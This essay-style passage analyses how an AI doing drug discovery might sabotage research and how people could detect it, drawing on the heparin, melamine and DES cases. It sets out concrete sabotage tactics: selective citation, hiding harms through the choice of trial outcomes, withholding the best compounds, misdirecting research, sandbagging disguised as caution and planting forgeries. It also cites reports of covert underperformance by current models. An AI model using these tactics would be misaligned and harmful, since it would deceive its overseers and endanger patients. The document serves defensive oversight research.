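Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. In November 2007, dialysis patients at a children's hospital in Missouri began having sudden reactions to it, such as facial swelling and a racing heart. The hospital alerted health officials, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 states. Investigators linked the outbreak to heparin from one company, Baxter, whose raw material came from China.

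The heparin contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap, chemically modified substance almost certainly added to save money. The standard potency test measured how much a sample slowed the clotting of sheep plasma, and the adulterant slows clotting too. NMR and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by size and charge, both detected it. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths that may have been connected to the contaminated heparin. In June 2008 the US Pharmacopeia, which sets the official tests for medicines in the United States, added both methods to its requirements for heparin. In 2009 it replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures heparin's effect on a particular clotting factor.

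The 2008 milk scandal in China followed a similar pattern. Milk collectors watered down raw milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical, to hide the dilution. Laboratories estimated the protein in milk from its nitrogen. *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine* explains that the usual methods measure total nitrogen, whether or not it comes from protein. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so the watered milk seemed to contain enough protein.

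The melamine fraud was discovered because babies became ill. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that parents were complaining to the manufacturer, Sanlu, by December 2007. Sanlu detected melamine in its products in June 2008 but didn't tell the local government until August, and the provincial government learned of it only on 9 September. By December 2008 the authorities had counted 294,000 affected children, six of whom had died. There were probably more cases, because many children with kidney stones had no symptoms.

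Laboratories now test for melamine itself, typically with mass spectrometry. China set limits of 1 mg per kilogram for infant formula and 2.5 mg per kilogram for other foods, and Europe, the United States and Canada adopted them, according to *Occurrence of 5-Hydroxymethylfurfural, Acrylamide, 3-Monochloro-1,2-Propanoldiol and Melamine in Infant Formulas*. Some of the contaminated formula had contained 4,700 mg per kilogram.

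In both cases the routine test measured a proxy for what mattered, and the people who beat it only needed to know how it worked. The protein test's weakness was already known, since melamine in pet food had caused kidney failure in American pets in 2007. The new tests differ in how much they cover. A melamine test would miss another nitrogen-rich chemical, whereas NMR can reveal many adulterants that nobody thought to look for.

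Both frauds were discovered because the adulterants made people ill, which the adulterators did not want. A harmless filler that passed the tests might never have been noticed, so we can learn little from the known cases about how often such frauds succeed.

### A harm that took three decades to find

Starting in 1940, US doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. Studies in the 1950s showed that it did not work, but some doctors kept prescribing it. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* estimates that 5 to 10 million Americans, counting mothers and children, had been exposed to it by 1971.

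That year, researchers linked it to clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix, in women whose mothers had taken it. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*, a 2025 review, describes seven patients aged 15 to 22 whom one Boston hospital treated between 1966 and 1969. The cluster stood out because vaginal cancers are rare and mostly affect women over 50. About 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the disease.

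Some of the drug's harms were common. The National Cancer Institute puts the risk of premature delivery by age 45 at 53% for exposed daughters, compared with 18% for other women. A study with about 30 women in each group would have had a good chance of detecting a difference that large, but only after the daughters had grown up and become pregnant. The institute has followed exposed families since 1992, but evidence of a raised risk of pancreatic cancer appeared only in 2021, and researchers are still studying the grandchildren.

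DES was an extreme case, but long delays are common. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that for drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of the harm and ten years to the first withdrawal. The delays appeared to shorten over the decades, but this is partly an artefact of the data ending in 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the list only if somebody withdrew it within eight years. The list also leaves out every drug whose harm nobody has yet found.

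### Harms that a sound trial can miss

| Harm | Evidence that tends to miss it | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Trials of ordinary size | Larger safety studies and monitoring after approval |
| Delayed | Trials that end within months | Registers that follow patients, and where relevant their children, for decades |
| Confined to a subgroup | Average results, and trials that exclude the subgroup | Enrolling the kinds of people who will take the drug, and planning comparisons by age, sex, genes and other medicines |
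| Outside the measured outcomes | Trials that record only a stand-in, such as a blood marker | Counting deaths and hospital stays from any cause |

Few trials are as large as the rule of three requires to exclude a rare harm. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

An average can hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose the fibrosis compound saves 90% of patients 100 ml of lung capacity a year but makes the other 10% lose an extra 200 ml. The average patient still gains 70 ml, and the trial succeeds. The standard deviation would be about 201 ml in the treated group and 180 ml in the placebo group, but a trial with 150 patients per group would usually miss a difference that small. The trial may also not include the people at risk. Gossner and colleagues estimate that infants fed the most affected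 formula took in 40–120 times the tolerable daily amount of melamine, while adults took in at most 3.5 times that amount. A study of adults would have greatly underestimated the danger to infants.

A trial can miss very large harms in outcomes it doesn't measure. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which were expected to save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) cites these drugs as a case in which industry funded the studies of heart rhythm but not those of deaths. An AI that chose the fibrosis trial's outcomes could hide a harm in the same way, by proposing an outcome that the compound improves and leaving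 out one that it worsens. Counting deaths from any cause is a good safeguard because it doesn't require anyone to guess how the compound might kill.

### True results that mislead

A source can also mislead by choosing which of other people's results to pass on. Weatherall and colleagues studied this with a computer simulation of the tobacco industry's methods. In it, scientists repeatedly test a treatment slightly better than the old one and report every result honestly. A propagandist passes on to policy makers only the results in which the new treatment did worse. The policy makers also hear from some of the scientists directly and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. In many runs, the scientists reached the right conclusion while the policy makers became almost certain of the wrong one.

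The method depends on small studies. Suppose a new drug helps 60% of patients and the old one helps 50%. In a study of ten patients, there is a 17% chance that fewer than half improve on the new drug. About 17 of a hundred such studies will therefore seem to favour the old drug, which is enough for a persuasive literature review. If the same 1,000 patients instead take part in ten studies of 100, each study has less than a 2% chance of misleading, and the propagandist will probably have nothing to cite.

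Weatherall and colleagues conclude that the public can be misled without outright fraud, which is often riskier and less effective than selecting evidence. But the policy makers in their model treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample and may count the same study twice. A checker who knows that a source has selected its evidence can discount it.

An AI reviewing the literature on the fibrosis enzyme could cite 30 genuine papers accurately and leave out 60 that disagree. Looking up the references or rerunning the analyses would find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, somebody else has to search the literature by a method fixed in advance and give large studies more weight than small ones. Weatherall and colleagues found that policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive.

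### Withheld candidates and unproductive questions

If an AI leaves the best compound off its list, no laboratory test, forensic test or trial can detect the omission, and an auditor who reads the AI's files will find no flaw in them. Testing a random sample of rejected compounds helps against large-scale withholding, but the sample covers only compounds the AI was asked to rank, so it can't include a molecule the AI could have designed but didn't.

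The AI could instead steer research towards questions that aren't useful. Industries have done this with sound science. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry valued this true finding because it drew attention away from cigarettes. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of those projects, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food.

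Research can drift this way without any bad intention. Na Narong, Croft and Hartman warn in a position paper that research is already narrowing towards problems that suit AI. This drift makes deliberate steering very hard to recognise. If an AI spends three years proposing variants of one enzyme blocker, each slightly better than the last, every paper may be correct and the field may still have missed a better target. Honest research runs into dead ends too, so poor results are weak evidence of sabotage. A funder can limit the damage by reserving part of its budget for questions that people or unrelated systems have chosen, and comparing the results of each part over several years.

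### Checks designed by the same AI

A source that designs its own test can choose one it will pass. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an overview of clinical trials from 2006 in which most of the industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be run honestly and still not show whether a competitor's drug is better.

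Even an honest AI can reject true scientific claims when asked to check its own work. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested groups of AI agents that proposed claims, criticised them and tried to refute them. The agents rejected or set aside far more true claims than before, because they tended to answer "uncertain" to avoid being wrong. A dishonest AI could use this tendency as cover, since if it raised doubts to get a good compound set aside, it would seem merely too cautious.

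The checker should therefore take the outcomes, the comparison drug and the safety tests from someone other than the AI, or from a standard list for the disease. The AI can still help if it is allowed to add tests to the list but not remove any. Under this rule, a dishonest AI could waste money on unnecessary tests, but it couldn't make the testing less thorough.

### How much a saboteur would have to foresee

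There is a strong argument that harmful compounds are less of a danger than they may seem. To hurt patients with a compound that passes honest tests, the AI has to know something about human biology that the checkers don't know and that their experiments won't reveal. Cell studies, animal studies or early trials can detect the harm from most dangerous compounds, so the AI needs one that looks safe in all of them but harms patients in ordinary use.

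Each independent test makes it harder for subtle sabotage to pass. If the AI can find a harmful compound with an 80% chance of passing any one test, and the tests are unrelated, the compound has a 26% chance of passing six tests and an 11% chance of passing ten. These tests are also harder for the AI to rehearse than forensic tests on a spreadsheet, because they involve real tissue and patients.

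Evidence on how well AI models predict experiments partly supports this argument. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged outcomes more predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however confident they were. A saboteur with that weakness could not tell which of its plans would work. But the study included models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are now well behind the best, and a saboteur can choose a question it understands unusually well.

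The saboteur may also get many attempts. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) puts the share of drug candidates that win FDA approval at about one in ten, so a source whose compounds keep failing doesn't stand out. If an AI supplies one compound to each of 20 laboratories, and its sabotage has an 11% chance of succeeding with each, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

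Withholding and misdirection avoid most of these difficulties, because the AI doesn't have to predict how any test will turn out and leaves no false statement for anyone to find. These tactics also seem closer to what current models do. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

The damage from withholding is limited, though, because an AI can withhold only what it can find, and withholding matters only until someone else finds the same thing. If human chemists would have discovered the compound a year later, the loss is a year's delay. The loss grows as AI systems pull ahead of human researchers and as laboratories come to depend on fewer AI systems. A sabotaged medicine that passes every honest test would be more dramatic, but it seems less likely than slow losses from omission,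 which are easier to cause and could go unnoticed for years.

### What the safeguards assume and cost

**Several unrelated sources.** Suppose three AI systems each have a 30% chance of overlooking a given good compound. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it 2.7% of the time. If one system deliberately withholds it, the compound is missed 9% of the time, whereas a laboratory using that system alone would never see it. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran the results on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independence would predict. *Probably not*, a set of University of Washington course slides, describes the benefit of multiple versions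 as additive but not multiplicative. AI systems that learned from much the same text may overlap even more. Each extra source also gives people more candidates to examine.

If 20 compounds have passed every test and one is sabotaged, choosing at random will pick the sabotaged one 5% of the time, whereas the AI might recommend it every time. But random choice gives up the AI's knowledge of which compound is best. If the compounds' true benefits average 100 ml of lung capacity with a standard deviation of 20 ml, the best of the 20 would add about 37 ml more than a random one. Random choice also doesn't help if the AI filled the whole list with compounds that share the same fault.

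**Tests chosen after submission.** The Olympic authorities have used this safeguard since 2004. They store athletes' samples so that laboratories can retest them with methods that didn't exist at the time, which the athletes couldn't have prepared for. The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports that retests of 2,727 samples from London found 73 violations, mostly through a new test for long-lasting traces of steroids. In January 2026 the agency announced further positive results from samples that had tested negative in Rio ten years earlier.

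A laboratory could do the same with sealed vials of the fibrosis compound and blood from trial patients. It would have to choose each test after the AI had handed over the compound but before anyone saw the result. Otherwise, it could keep testing until it got the answer it wanted. Even so, a sound compound put through 20 such tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least one, so the laboratory would need to repeat any test the compound failed. Storage also costs money, and the IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* mentions a budget of up to $5 million for keeping one set of samples for up to ten years. The bigger problem in medicine is that a test invented in 2036 comes too late for patients who took the drug in 2030.

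**Staged release.** A regulator can let a small number of closely watched patients take a drug first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This works only if the harm appears early enough, which it often does. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that the FDA took safety action on 36 of 52 cancer drugs it had approved early, a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. But the pause for DES would have had to last more than 15 years for the first cancers to appear. Pausing also keeps good drugs from people who need them.

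**Familiar chemistry.** Checkers can better predict how a compound will behave if it resembles many that people have already taken. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) found more adverse reactions to novel drugs. Krieger and colleagues found that for each standard deviation of extra chemical novelty, a drug candidate was 24% less likely to win approval, but its patents were worth about 10% more. A rule against unfamiliar molecules would therefore give up some of the most valuable drugs, including the kind that people most hope to get from AI. Familiarity also doesn't help if the vial contains something other than the drug on the label. Doctors had used heparin for about 70 years when the adulterated batches arrived.

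### When to reject the result

Sometimes the remaining doubt justifies rejecting a compound that has passed every check. Suppose 10,000 patients could take the fibrosis compound. If it is sound, it prevents 200 deaths a year. If it is sabotaged, it kills one in five of the patients who take it, and doctors notice after a year and stop prescribing it. The table compares three choices over two years. In the staged release, 500 patients take the compound in the first year, and all 10,000 take it in the second if nothing has gone wrong.

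| Choice | If the compound is sound | If it is sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 400 deaths prevented | 2,000 deaths caused |
| Staged release | 210 deaths prevented | 100 deaths caused |
| Reject | None | None |

Releasing the compound to everyone is best if the probability of sabotage is below about 9%. Staged release is best between about 9% and about 68%, and rejecting the compound is best above that. If the harm takes longer than two years to appear, staged release gives no warning, and rejecting the compound is best above about 17%.

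Nobody can calculate the probability of sabotage precisely, but the comparison still helps. A checker can be fairly tolerant if the harm would show early in a small group of patients. Rejection makes more sense if the harm could be delayed or irreversible, if a decent treatment already exists, or if the people taking the drug are healthy. An AI-designed drug given to healthy infants to prevent a mild illness should face a much stricter standard than one for a deadly lung disease. A checker should also reject any result that depends on evidence only the AI can supply.

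Researchers can reject the compound and still use the idea behind it. If the enzyme passes the independent tests of mechanism, a chemist can design a different molecule to block it, without the AI's help. This may take several years, but it removes the risk that the AI built a hidden fault into its own molecule.

An AI that wanted to keep a good drug from patients could exploit a checker's readiness to reject. It could plant an easily detected forgery in the supporting data, so that the checker discards the compound along with the data. When a checker catches a source lying about a promising compound, it is therefore still worth asking an independent laboratory to test the compound.
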